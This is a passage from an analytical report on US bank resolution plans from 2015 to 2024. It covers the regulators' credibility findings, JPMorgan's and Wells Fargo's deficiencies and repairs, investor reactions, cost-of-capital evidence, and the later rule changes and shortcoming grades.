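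The FDIC had recently written a framework for deciding whether weaknesses in a plan made it deficient. FDIC officials told the GAO that they used the framework to judge whether a plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made resolution planning part of its governance. The Federal Reserve had used the FDIC's framework in discussions between the agencies and was writing its own. Neither agency had shown a framework to the banks or the public, and the FDIC considered its framework confidential supervisory information.

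Nearly all of the eight large banking groups that discussed the issue with the GAO considered credibility a subjective standard that the agencies had not clearly defined. One worried that banks might waste time and money working toward an unclear goal. Two pointed out that a bank could be resolved in more than one way and said they did not know which ways the agencies would accept. Officials replied that the decision required judgment, because the same weakness could be much more serious at one bank than at another.

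This is a reasonable defense of using judgment, but it does not explain why the criteria had to be secret. The GAO noted that both agencies already publish the manuals their examiners use to inspect banks. Publishing the criteria would help banks find their own weaknesses and let the public see whether the two agencies were applying the same test. Two academics told the auditors that the agencies were asking for too much trust, given how regulators had performed before 2008.

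The GAO made three recommendations to both agencies, which agreed with all of them:

1. They should publish information about their frameworks for deciding whether a plan is credible.
2. They should publish the criteria they used to let smaller filers submit reduced plans. For 2015, they had allowed 90 companies to do so without explaining how they chose them.
3. They should replace the annual filing cycle. The agencies needed about nine months on average to review plans and reply, and a bank could need three more to get its own internal approval, which left almost no time to fix anything.

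The GAO did not recommend publishing the feedback letters. The agencies released them the morning after the GAO's report came out, so they had probably already decided to publish them.

### The findings of April 13, 2016

On April 13, 2016, the agencies announced their findings on the 2015 plans of the eight US G-SIBs in a press release, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). For the first time, they jointly determined that plans were not credible. The five plans they rejected were from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon (now BNY), JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo.

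With the announcement, the Federal Reserve published redacted copies of the letters sent to all eight banks. The agencies also published new guidance for the next round of plans and a document of about 20 pages, *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations* (2016), in which they explained how they had reviewed the plans and summarized each letter.

In the framework, the agencies listed seven areas central to their review: capital, liquidity, governance, operations, legal structure, derivatives and trading, and responsiveness, meaning whether the bank had done what the agencies had previously told it to do. Each agency had one team for each bank and another for each issue, so that it could examine each plan as a whole and compare how all the banks had handled the same issue.

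The table shows the deficiencies that both agencies found at each of the five banks, as the Federal Reserve and FDIC summarized them.

| Category | Bank of America | Bank of New York Mellon | JPMorgan Chase | State Street | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | None | None | None | Questionable assumptions about the capital its strategy needed | None |
| Liquidity | Inadequate models for holding cash where needed and estimating needs in resolution | None | Inadequate models for holding cash where needed and estimating needs in resolution | Inadequate analysis of the cash its entities would need | None |
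| Governance | Vague triggers for supporting subsidiaries and filing for bankruptcy | None | Vague triggers for action, including the bankruptcy filing | None | Material errors in the plan |
| Operations | None | Too little progress on shared services; doubtful assumptions about a temporary "bridge bank" | None | Too little progress on shared services | Too little progress on shared services and on the ability to sell off regional units |
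| Legal structure | None | Had not applied its own criteria to all material entities | Inadequate criteria; too few workable options for selling businesses | Underdeveloped criteria | Underdeveloped criteria |
| Derivatives and trading | None | None | Weak support for its plan to shrink trading, and no fallback | None | None |

A longer list does not necessarily mean a worse plan. The agencies wrote that the nature of the deficiencies, rather than their number, determined how much work a bank had to do. Wells Fargo's errors are probably the most embarrassing entry in the table. The agencies said the errors undermined confidence in the bank's preparedness and told it to set up quality control for its filings, including checks that financial information about its subsidiaries was consistent. But Wells Fargo was also the only one of the five without shortcomings on top of its deficiencies.

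The agencies disagreed about two of the other banks. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's plan not credible. The main weaknesses at Goldman Sachs involved derivatives and how it estimated its cash needs after a failure. At Morgan Stanley, the main weakness was the cash it had available for resolution. Because neither finding was joint, these weaknesses counted as shortcomings, which the banks had until July 2017 to address.

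Each agency had therefore failed six of the eight plans, and only Citigroup's had passed with both. Because the agencies had to agree before they could threaten penalties, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided that threat even though each had a plan that one agency believed did not meet the legal standard. The agencies did not explain in the announcement or the framework why they disagreed. Even the officials who wrote the letters seem to have had difficulty keeping the labels straight. The Federal Reserve and FDIC had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter because a drafting error had labeled a shortcoming as a deficiency.

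Citigroup's shortcomings mainly concerned the triggers that would prompt its managers and directors to act. In the New York Times report *US rejects 'living will' plans of most large banks*, Eavis called the result a significant achievement for a bank with such sprawling global operations.

The five banks whose plans failed had until October 1, 2016, to correct their deficiencies or risk stricter requirements. That gave them more than five months instead of the usual 90 days. They did not have to file a full plan in 2016. The other three had to send a progress report by the same date, and all eight had to publish an explanation of what they had done or planned to do. The next full plans were due on July 1, 2017. The agencies were still assessing the four foreign banks.

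Both agencies must agree before a plan can fail, but once the bank has responded, either agency can clear it. Under the framework, the deficiencies remain in force unless "one or both agencies" decide that the bank has fixed them.

### JPMorgan's liquidity deficiency

JPMorgan's plan had four deficiencies, and the agencies discussed liquidity first. The underlying question was whether the parent could access the group's cash in time to support its subsidiaries.

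JPMorgan's plan depended on moving large amounts of cash around the group during a crisis. The parent intended to put cash into several material entities, including its American securities dealers, just before filing for bankruptcy, but the agencies blacked out the amount. The parent planned to withdraw some of that cash from deposits at a foreign branch, whose name and location the agencies also blacked out.

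The Federal Reserve and FDIC doubted that the money would arrive. Foreign authorities might engage in ring-fencing, which means keeping a bank's local assets in the country to protect local creditors. They would have more reason to do so if the branch was short of cash itself, and the agencies saw three ways this could happen:

- Outside parties that dealt directly with the branch could withdraw their money.
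- An unnamed lender provided the branch with substantial overnight funding and could stop.
- An unnamed affiliate depended on the branch for funding and could draw heavily on a commitment the branch had made.

If the branch did not return the parent's deposits in time, the parent might be unable to support the subsidiaries that its strategy was supposed to save. The agencies also noted that the distribution of cash within the group appeared to have changed since JPMorgan filed the plan, which made them less certain that the bank was following a consistent method.

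The Federal Reserve and the FDIC told JPMorgan to build a model covering at least 30 days of stress. For each material entity, including foreign branches, the model had to start with the entity's cash and the assets it could sell quickly, then subtract the money it would lose. The bank had to hold enough liquid assets to cover the sum of the shortfalls, and could not assume that a surplus in one entity would be available to another.

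A simplified example shows how much difference this makes. The figures are invented.

| Part of the group | Liquid assets | Expected net outflows | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank | $100 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion surplus |
| Securities dealer | $30 billion | $45 billion | $15 billion shortfall |
| Foreign branch | $40 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion shortfall |
| Whole group | $170 billion | $175 billion | $5 billion shortfall |

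If cash moves freely, the group needs only $5 billion more. Under the agencies' method, the main bank's surplus does not offset the other shortfalls, so the group needs $25 billion more for the dealer and the branch. In general, the amount needed is the sum of max(0, outflows − liquid assets) over all material entities.

JPMorgan also had to treat loans within the group as if they came from outside lenders. If one subsidiary had borrowed overnight from another without collateral, the model had to assume that the loan would not be renewed. This is pessimistic for companies with the same owner, but realistic if a regulator orders one of them to stop lending to the others.

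The agencies told JPMorgan to balance its spare cash between the parent and the subsidiaries, rather than hold all of it in the subsidiaries. Cash already in a subsidiary does not have to cross a border in a crisis, but a different subsidiary may need it. The parent can send its cash wherever losses occur, provided it arrives in time.

The second half of the deficiency concerned the period after the parent's bankruptcy filing, for which JPMorgan had not given the agencies enough daily forecasts to show how its subsidiaries would stabilize. The plan had daily cash flows for the first seven and last four days of the period leading up to bankruptcy, but for only three days after the filing. It also left out some flows within the group, such as collateral subsidiaries would have to send one another on derivatives trades. The agencies required an estimate of each material entity's minimum operating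 cash and its peak daily needs throughout the stabilization period.

The regulators wanted the directors to use this estimate to decide when the parent might have to file for bankruptcy. The parent has to file while it still has enough cash to cover what the subsidiaries will need afterward. This linked the liquidity deficiency to the governance deficiency. JPMorgan's instructions for its board listed many actions to take as the bank weakened, but did not tie them to specific triggers. Without clear triggers, a bank could run out of money before its directors acted, even if it had an excellent liquidity model.

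### What the public could now read about JPMorgan

JPMorgan's public section, online since July 2015, was the bank's own account of its plan, and JPMorgan was among the banks that had generally presented their plans as workable. Anyone could now compare that account with a joint finding that the plan was not credible.

The letter gave much of the reasoning behind that finding. The Federal Reserve and FDIC explained that JPMorgan's main bank owned its British securities dealer through several layers of intermediate companies, and that this could complicate or delay an attempt to restore the dealer's capital. The parent could put the money in directly, but that might trigger legal limits on the main bank's dealings with the dealer, which relied on the bank for funding. Banks had often left intermediate companies off their public lists of material entities, and the letter showed how these companies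 can matter in a failure.

The agencies blacked out several kinds of information:

- the size of the parent's planned support and of the flows between the branch and its affiliates
- the names of the branch and affiliates involved in the liquidity problem
- the businesses that JPMorgan might sell, and some of the obstacles to selling them
- several passages quoted from the plan, including one about what the directors would know and when
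- parts of the description of the progress JPMorgan had made

The risk of a run and the protection of trade secrets explain the first three fairly well. The reasons for withholding the quotation about the directors are less obvious. The agencies cited the quotation as evidence that the board might not get information in time. A general sentence about reporting to directors would not help a competitor or cause a run, but outsiders could not judge whether the quotation was general.

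Opinions differed on how much the redactions mattered. Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues (2016), in *Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans*, a note by lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, called them "limited". The bloggers Martens and Martens (2016), in *The Fed Sends a Frightening Letter to JPMorgan and Corporate Media Yawns*, complained of large redacted blocks "in critical areas" of the 19-page letter. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the agencies' argument was still readable, but the amounts were redacted, so outsiders could not tell whether the possible shortfall was minor or disastrous.

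The framework contained much less about JPMorgan than the letter did. It summarized the liquidity deficiency in two brief statements that the bank's models were inadequate, followed by the required repairs. It was more useful than the letter for comparing the eight banks and understanding how the agencies had assessed them. A reader of the letter alone would not have known that Bank of America had nearly the same liquidity problem, or that four of the five failing banks had a deficiency in legal structure.

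The GAO later marked its recommendation on the frameworks as implemented, but the agencies had not published a scoring method or a threshold for failure. They found that vague triggers were a deficiency in the Bank of America and JPMorgan plans, but treated weaknesses in Citigroup's triggers as only shortcomings. The difference may have been justified, but the agencies did not explain it in the framework.

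### Reactions to the findings

The banks were conciliatory. Wells Fargo said it was disappointed but considered the feedback "constructive and valuable", according to American Banker. It promised to address the findings by October, but its revised plan would also fail. Goldman Sachs pointed to its "significant progress", and Citigroup's chief executive, Michael Corbat, said the bank would work on its shortcomings, as the Lincoln Daily News reported. The agencies had asked what would happen if a bank failed, but the Financial Services Forum (2016), a trade group for large financial companies, discussed the industry's general health. It said that capital, which makes failure less likely, had doubled over the previous six years and that liquidity had tripled.

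Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the agencies to order major divestitures and, ideally, to break up the banks completely. Naylor (2016), in *Federal Regulators Publicly Acknowledge That Five Big Banks Fail Credibility Test*, argued on the group's behalf that JPMorgan specializes in reorganizing other companies, so if it could not explain how to dispose of its own business in an orderly way, the task must be impossible.

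In 2014 Hoenig had started from nearly the same fact and concluded the opposite, that banks with so much expertise had no excuse for a bad plan. The letter to JPMorgan supports Hoenig more than Naylor. The agencies mostly required better models, clearer triggers and more detailed options for selling businesses, and they would hardly have given the bank until October to produce these if they had thought it impossible. They had also not reached the stage at which the law would let them order a divestiture. But JPMorgan had been filing plans since 2012 and still did not have an adequate model of its own cash needs, so Naylor's suspicion that the bank was too complicated had some basis.

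Lawyers had been more concerned with the standard itself. One bankruptcy attorney told the GAO before the announcement that everyone would benefit if the agencies were more open about their standards and let banks work together on common obstacles. The framework and letters helped with both problems, since each bank could now read most of what the agencies had told its competitors. But when an FDIC advisory committee met the day after the announcement to discuss the reviews, notes by Delta Strategy Group (2016) record that the definition of "material entity" was not standardized and needed more clarity.

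In 2014, Cleary Gottlieb had raised the harder question of how the agencies would treat obstacles that no bank could remove by itself. Its main example was cooperation between countries, which depends on governments. The agencies gave a partial answer in their letter to JPMorgan. They did not expect the bank to secure foreign regulators' cooperation, but they required it to plan for cash that those regulators might trap.

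## How the banks responded and what publication changed, 2016 to 2018

On October 4, 2016, the agencies posted the public portions of all eight banks' responses to the April findings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016), the agencies had required a public portion from every bank "to foster transparency" but had not yet reviewed any of the submissions. The five failing banks explained how they had corrected their deficiencies, and the other three reported progress on their shortcomings.

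JPMorgan and Wells Fargo made nearly the same claim. In its *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016), JPMorgan wrote that it believed its submission was credible and responded fully to all its deficiencies. In its *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016), Wells Fargo wrote that it believed it had remedied all three of its deficiencies. The public had only the banks' claims for ten weeks, until the agencies agreed with JPMorgan and disagreed with Wells Fargo.

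Wells Fargo also argued that it was simple. It had only five material entities, including the parent, and its main bank held about 90 percent of the group's assets. It had eliminated more than 1,200 legal entities since buying the bank Wachovia at the end of 2008. But in their April letter (Federal Reserve, 2016), the agencies had already credited it with eliminating many entities and had still found its legal structure criteria deficient. They wanted rules for deciding which subsidiaries the bank should have, which its record of closures did not provide.

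The banks were more open about their weaknesses than in 2015. Wells Fargo summarized each of its deficiencies and explained that errors in its 2015 plan had forced it to resubmit the supporting financial analysis. It had little to gain from leaving this out, since the agencies' letter was public.

### How JPMorgan repaired its liquidity plan

In April, the agencies had worried that foreign authorities would trap the cash that JPMorgan's parent kept at an unnamed foreign branch. The agencies also ordered an analysis of the links between two branches and an affiliate, and blacked out all three names.

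In October, JPMorgan reported that it had done this analysis for its main bank's London and New York branches and its British securities dealer. It had also moved some of the parent's deposits from London to New York. The report almost certainly disclosed information the agencies had redacted. Naming the London branch was probably less risky after JPMorgan had moved the deposits, but the amounts stayed secret.

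Moving the deposits addressed the problem directly because British regulators have no control over cash in New York. The agencies' method also let JPMorgan count deposits at its main bank's US branch toward the liquid assets it needed.

The larger change was a new company, JPMorgan Chase Holdings, between the parent and most of its subsidiaries. A support agreement that took effect on October 1, 2016, sets out how it works:

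1. While the group is healthy, the parent transfers most of its assets to the new company, including its stakes in nearly all its subsidiaries except the main bank. The new company has no outside creditors, and it gives the parent a line of credit to help it pay its debts.
2. When the parent's bankruptcy is imminent, the credit line ends. The new company and the main bank must then support any material entity that cannot meet its near-term needs, with the main bank responsible first for its own subsidiaries.
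3. After the parent files for bankruptcy, the new company passes to a trust that holds it for the parent's creditors. It can continue to support the subsidiaries.

JPMorgan argued that moving the assets while it was clearly solvent would strengthen its defense if creditors challenged the transfers in court. The agreement also uses collateral to secure the subsidiaries' claims to support. JPMorgan disclosed the new company and the agreement to investors in a securities filing.

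JPMorgan also rebuilt its model of how much cash each entity would need after the parent's bankruptcy filing. The requirement for an entity is:

minimum operating cash + the highest point that its cumulative net outflows reach

Suppose a securities dealer needs $5 billion to operate. After the filing it loses $10 billion in cash on the first day and $8 billion on the second, gains $3 billion on the third, loses $6 billion on the fourth and gains $5 billion on the fifth. Its cumulative outflows are $10 billion, $18 billion, $15 billion, $21 billion and $16 billion, so it needs $5 billion plus the peak of $21 billion, or $26 billion. The agencies objected to the 2015 plan because it had daily forecasts for only three days after the filing. A three-day forecast would have put this hypothetical dealer's need at $23 billion, leaving it short on the fourth day.

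JPMorgan now used these estimates to decide when its directors should vote on bankruptcy, which also helped to correct the deficiency in governance. It described its other repairs more briefly:

| Problem the agencies found | Remedy JPMorgan published |
|---|---|
| Vague triggers for action | Capital and liquidity thresholds, any one of which is enough to require a decision |
| Inadequate criteria for legal structure | New criteria, and a decision to remove several companies between the main bank and the British securities dealer |
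| Too few workable options for selling businesses | 16 businesses it could sell, with an analysis of buyers and an electronic data room for each |
| Weak support for its plan to shrink trading | A model in which it unwinds 95 percent of its investment bank's derivatives in 18 months |

The public could follow the design of these repairs but had to rely on the agencies' next verdict to learn whether they were adequate, because JPMorgan did not disclose the thresholds or the size of the new company's cash buffer.

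### The December verdict and the restrictions on Wells Fargo

On December 13, 2016, the agencies announced that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street had corrected their deficiencies. The decision was unanimous at both agencies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Wells Fargo had corrected its governance deficiency but not the ones in legal structure and shared services. For the first time, the agencies used the penalties in section 165(d):

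- **Immediately:** Wells Fargo and its subsidiaries could not establish international bank entities or acquire any nonbank subsidiary.
- **If its next submission, due March 31, 2017, also failed:** the agencies would cap its nonbank and broker-dealer assets at their levels on September 30, 2016.
- **If it had not corrected the deficiencies within two years, by December 13, 2018:** the agencies could move to the last statutory step and order it to sell assets or operations.

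The immediate restrictions still allowed Wells Fargo to expand the businesses it already owned, but they interrupted a series of acquisitions, as American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* pointed out. The bank had completed its purchase of an investment manager in October and a commercial lending business in Australia and New Zealand in August.

The agencies published their letters to all five banks. American Banker reported the agencies' criticism that much of Wells Fargo's approach to legal structure consisted of a few sentences of aspirational guidance. The bank had not explained how it would evaluate factors such as size, growth prospects and links within the group, or how it would keep its structure in line with its strategy.

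Some press coverage was harsher than the finding. *Wells Fargo Faces Sanctions After Failing ‘Living Wills’ Test* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, opened by saying that regulators had claimed Wells Fargo "would damage financial markets if it were pushed to bankruptcy". The agencies referred more narrowly in their announcement to two uncorrected deficiencies and the "resolvability risks" they posed.

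Wells Fargo submitted another revision in March 2017. On April 24, the agencies unanimously found that the bank had corrected the remaining deficiencies, and they lifted the restrictions after 132 days without imposing the asset cap. They published this letter too. It highlighted the bank's work on its legal structure and its better mapping of shared services, according to Fox Business' *Fed, FDIC Say Wells Fargo 'Remediated Deficiencies' in 2015 Living Will*. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) made clear that the decision covered only the 2015 plan. That December, Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the agencies had found no deficiencies in its next full plan.

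The threat of penalties seems a likelier reason than publication for the speed of these repairs. JPMorgan had received a private letter in 2014 and still had four deficiencies in its 2015 plan, but it corrected all of them within six months of the published letter of April 2016. Unlike the 2014 letter, the April letter also carried a joint finding and a deadline with penalties. The agencies could have made the same threat privately.

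Publication had a clearer effect on what outsiders knew. Without the December announcement, the agencies' websites would still have shown Wells Fargo's claim to have corrected all three deficiencies, with no indication that the agencies disagreed.

### How investors reacted

The usual way to measure the effect of an announcement on share prices is an event study. A researcher estimates how a bank's shares normally move with the market and subtracts that expected return from the actual one:

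abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α and β come from the bank's returns before the announcement. There seems to be no published event study of the April or December 2016 verdicts using prices of shares, bonds or credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and so cost more when default looks more likely).

The available evidence is much cruder. According to Fox's *Regulators intent on key plans*, a report for the data company SNL Financial, Wells Fargo's shares rose 2.64 percent on April 13 and those of the other seven banks rose more than 3 percent. These are raw returns, and JPMorgan also reported its quarterly earnings that morning, so the figures could hide a modest negative reaction. A large one is hard to reconcile with them, since the shares of four of the failing banks rose more than 3 percent, as did those of the three banks that had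 escaped a joint finding.

The verdict on Wells Fargo had surprised at least two of the people Fox quoted, so investors had probably not anticipated it. Investors may just have expected the banks to fix their plans. Analysts at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods expected all five to have their repairs ready by October. The analysts were most concerned about State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, both of which passed in December, but they also saw a greater risk for Wells Fargo because of the errors in its plan. They were right that Wells Fargo was at risk, although the only deficiency it corrected was the one involving those errors.

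An event study of December would be even harder to interpret. Only one bank, Wells Fargo, failed the review, and it was already in a scandal over roughly two million fake accounts, for which it had agreed in September to pay $190 million. New allegations about its insurance sales had appeared three days before the verdict.

Even a precise estimate would be ambiguous. A failing grade is bad for shareholders if it leads to restrictions or higher capital requirements. But it also suggests the bank could not go through bankruptcy safely, which makes a government rescue more likely and could reassure its creditors. If these effects cancel out, prices barely move, even though investors have learned something important.

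Studies of related events give mixed results:

- In *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (2020), Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues examined twelve American and European stress tests from 2010 to 2018. Banks that failed saw strong drops in their share prices and wider spreads on their credit default swaps. Published grades can therefore move prices, but a stress test measures how well a bank would survive, which matters to investors well before any bankruptcy.
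- Winters, in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, found very limited share price reactions among the largest banks to the process of ending government guarantees. Some smaller banks had negative returns, the opposite of what one would expect if investors thought the largest banks were losing a valuable guarantee.

### What filing plans did to the cost of capital

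The evidence on the requirement to file is better. In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Cetorelli and Traina (2018) asked whether resolution plans made it more expensive for banks to raise money. Investors who expect a government rescue accept a lower return. A convincing plan for bankruptcy should make a rescue less likely and so raise the return they demand.

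They calculated each bank's cost of capital as a weighted average of what it pays for equity, deposits and other debt:

cost of capital = (E/V) × cost of equity + (D/V) × cost of deposits + (B/V) × cost of other debt

E, D and B are the amounts of each kind of funding, and V is their total. The two debt costs come from the bank's accounts. The cost of equity is harder to observe, so it was estimated as the rate of return that would reconcile the bank's share price with analysts' forecasts of its earnings.

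The sample covered 159 American banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to file plans. The filers were much larger than the other banks, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Cetorelli and Traina therefore compared each filer with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of banks that did not file, chosen to match the filer's cost of capital and other characteristics before the plans began. They measured how far the two diverged after the filer's first plan was due.

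On average, the filers' cost of capital rose by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), or about 10 percent of their total funding costs. The cost of equity rose by about 80 basis points, while the cost of deposits did not change detectably. They had expected this, since deposit insurance already protects most depositors. Multiplying each estimate by the bank's assets gives a total of about $42 billion a year, most of it from the eight G-SIBs:

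| Bank | April 2016 finding | Estimated change (basis points) | Implied cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Passed by both agencies | 76 | $14.2 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Failed by the FDIC only | 51 | $4.7 billion |
| Bank of America | Failed jointly | 43 | $9.2 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Failed by the Federal Reserve only | 32 | $2.4 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | Failed jointly | 27 | $6.1 billion |
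| Wells Fargo | Failed jointly | 9 | $1.2 billion |
| State Street | Failed jointly | 3 | $0.08 billion |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Failed jointly | 1 | $0.05 billion |

Citigroup, which had the only plan that satisfied both agencies, also had the largest increase. This is consistent with investors no longer expecting a rescue for the bank with the best plan, but the study cannot establish that, because it measures the change from each bank's first filing date, in 2012 or 2013, years before the April 2016 verdicts. It uses share prices and forecasts from the end of June each year, so only one year's equity figures follow the April verdict and none follow the December one. The study also cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of disclosure, because the banks had to publish a public section whenever they filed a full plan.

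A study of the effect of the verdicts themselves would have to compare the five failing banks with the other three before and after April 2016. It could detect only a large effect, because there are only eight banks and two of the three comparison banks had each failed with one agency.

The plans may also not account for all of the 22 basis points. The same banks faced new stress tests and tougher capital and liquidity rules in those years, as Cetorelli and Traina acknowledge. The staggered filing dates help separate the effect of the plans from that of the other rules, but they span only about 18 months. The paper describes the first filers as banks with at least $250 billion in total assets, although the 2011 rule based the threshold on nonbank assets. If the estimates follow that description, they count Wells Fargo as a filer a year too early.

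The synthetic controls are also imperfect. Before the plans began, the average filer had a market value of about $41 billion, compared with $9 billion for its control. The filer's cost of equity was also already 1.5 percentage points higher, though the separate match for equity may have been closer.

The increases were larger at banks that looked more dangerous to the financial system in 2011, which supports the idea that the plans reduced an implicit subsidy, but the 2011 risk measures explain only about a fifth of the variation. The largest increase, 88 basis points, was at Discover, a credit card lender with $69 billion in assets whose failure would be much less disruptive than State Street's. The true reduction in the subsidy could be larger than the estimate, because the filers also reduced their leverage, which made them safer and should have lowered their cost of capital. The journal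 version by Cetorelli and Traina (2021) reports the same 22 basis points.

American Banker's *Is 'too big to fail' over?* reports a less encouraging finding by other researchers at the New York Fed. The parent-only strategy puts losses on the parent's bondholders first, so the parent should pay noticeably more to borrow than its bank does. The researchers found that this gap had not widened as it should have if investors believed the new rules would work. Shareholders may have become less confident of a rescue while bondholders did not, but the two studies together leave considerable doubt about whether the plans changed investors' expectations.

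### Whether a failing grade could cause a run

None of the five banks suffered a run in 2016 after receiving a public failing grade, although one fear about publishing the agencies' findings is that such a grade would frighten creditors into withdrawing their money. At the end of June, after the April verdict, liquid assets made up about 28 percent of Wells Fargo's total assets, twice the share in 2010. Wells Fargo's plan failed again in December, during a scandal that had already led to its chief executive's departure, and the bank still did not suffer a run.

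This is good evidence that the agencies can publish a failing grade on a healthy bank without causing a panic. It is much weaker evidence about a bank in trouble, because creditors care about a resolution plan only to the extent that they think the bank might fail. Roughly, the extra interest a lender needs each year to cover its expected losses is:

p × (1 − r) × L

Here p is the chance that the bank fails that year, r is the chance that the government rescues the lender if the bank fails, and L is the share of the loan that the lender would lose without a rescue. Suppose no one expects a rescue, and a failing grade leads lenders to expect a loss of 30 percent in a bankruptcy instead of 10 percent. If the bank has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the extra interest rises from 1 basis point to 3, which hardly anyone would notice. If it has a 10 percent chance, the extra interest rises from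 100 basis points to 300, and an overnight lender would probably refuse to renew the loan at any interest rate.

Creditors also watch one another. In a calm market, a creditor who reads a bad verdict can assume that the others will leave their money in place. But in a crisis, such as the bank runs of 2023, an official statement that the bank cannot fail safely could be the signal for all of them to withdraw their money.

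Other conditions in 2016 were also favorable. The agencies gave the banks months to make repairs that most analysts expected them to complete, and blacked out the amounts by which the banks might run short of cash. The lack of a run is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the agencies had published those amounts, or if one of the five banks had already been losing its funding.

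## Graded findings and the bank failures of 2023, 2018 to 2024

The agencies have not jointly rejected a plan from any US G-SIB since Wells Fargo repaired its 2015 plan. In 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024 they found shortcomings, a milder grade, in some of the banks' plans. Over the same period, Congress and the agencies reduced the number of companies that file section 165(d) plans. In the spring of 2023, three large banks failed that were subject to the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks.

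### The 2018 law and the 2019 rule

In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. It immediately freed companies with less than $100 billion in assets from section 165(d) and raised the general threshold to $250 billion 18 months later. The agencies rewrote their joint rule in 2019 to match. Under the new rule, an American company with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets has to file a plan only if it has at least $75 billion in one of four risk categories: cross-border activity, nonbank assets, short-term borrowing from large investors, or commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.

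The Federal Reserve and FDIC estimated that the number of American filers would fall from 23 to 12, and foreign filers from 86 to 62. They expected the time companies spent on plans to fall by 60 percent, from about 1.07 million hours a year to 426,000. The eight US G-SIBs and four complex foreign banks accounted for about three-quarters of the expected savings, because they would file less often and every second plan would be a shorter, targeted one. The practical change was smaller than the estimate suggests, since the agencies had already been giving banks at least two years between filings.

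Under this schedule, a G-SIB sends the agencies a full plan only once every four years. Some commenters objected that a bank could change significantly between filings and that targeted plans would contain too little. The agencies answered that they could demand a full plan or an update at any time. The FDIC described the change as one of "frequency, not rigor" in its fact sheet *Amendments to Joint Resolution Plan Rule*.

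The rule also reduced what most filers have to publish. The public section of a full or targeted plan must still cover the eleven topics from 2011, but that of a reduced plan needs only four: the material entities, the core business lines, the principal officers and the strategy at a high level. The agencies estimated that 53 of the 74 remaining filers would submit reduced plans. Those companies no longer have to describe their funding or foreign operations to the public, even in general terms.

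### What each grade tells an outsider

The agencies had used the terms "deficiency" and "shortcoming" since 2016, and the 2019 rule formally defined them. A deficiency, which both agencies must find, could undermine the plan's feasibility, while a shortcoming only raises questions about it. The rule has no numerical test to distinguish them. The consequences differ more clearly, since only a deficiency triggers a 90-day deadline for a new plan and can lead to penalties.

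Every plan passed the agencies' reviews after 2016, so publishing only a pass or a fail would have told outsiders almost nothing. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) reported no deficiencies but identified shortcomings at four banks. Their *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019) had a reassuring headline but reported shortcomings at six of the eight banks.

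| Plans filed | Findings published | Joint deficiencies | US G-SIBs with a new shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | December 2017 | None | Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
| 2019 | December 2019 | None | Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| 2021 | November 2022 | None | Citigroup |
| 2023 | June 2024 | None | Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |

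The second grade lets a reader see which banks have unfinished work and whether they complete it. But it covers problems ranging from a weakness both agencies consider moderate to a plan one of them thinks would not work at all. The rule gives both cases the same label and consequences, so an outsider can distinguish them only if the agencies disclose that they disagreed.

### Citigroup's shortcomings of 2019 and 2022

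In 2016, Citigroup's plan was the only one that satisfied both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. In 2019, Citigroup was one of the six banks with a shortcoming, because the agencies doubted that these banks could reliably produce the data they would need in a crisis, such as the capital and liquidity of particular subsidiaries. In October 2020, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises Citigroup's main bank, took enforcement action over longstanding problems, including in risk management and data. The OCC imposed a $400 million penalty.

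Citigroup filed a targeted plan in July 2021. The agencies replied nearly 17 months later, although their rule normally gives them 12. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022) reported that all six banks had fixed their 2019 shortcomings, but that Citigroup had a new one in data quality and data management.

Citigroup's 2019 and 2022 shortcomings both concerned unreliable data, so an outsider would have had difficulty distinguishing the problem it had fixed from the new one. Citigroup's *2023 Resolution Plan* (2023), the bank's next public section, helps somewhat by classifying the 2019 shortcoming under governance mechanisms and tracing the 2022 one to an October 2020 enforcement order, which raised questions about whether the bank could produce accurate financial information under stress. The number of open shortcomings is a poor measure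 of progress because Citigroup had one in each year, and the agencies' announcement alone did not show how much progress the bank had made in between.

Citigroup acknowledged in its *Citi Statement on 2021 Resolution Plan* (2022) that it had "much more work to do" on its data, but remained confident that it could fail without using taxpayer funds. Investors may have been slightly disappointed. Boughedda (2022), in *Citigroup shares slide on resolution plan shortcomings*, reported that the shares were down more than 2 percent that day, though one day's movement without a comparison to the market is weak evidence.

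Rohit Chopra, who sat on the FDIC's board as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, thought the grade was too lenient and would have found a deficiency. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* (2022) argued that Citigroup had trouble estimating its capital and liquidity needs in ordinary times, so no one could reasonably expect it to estimate them accurately while failing.

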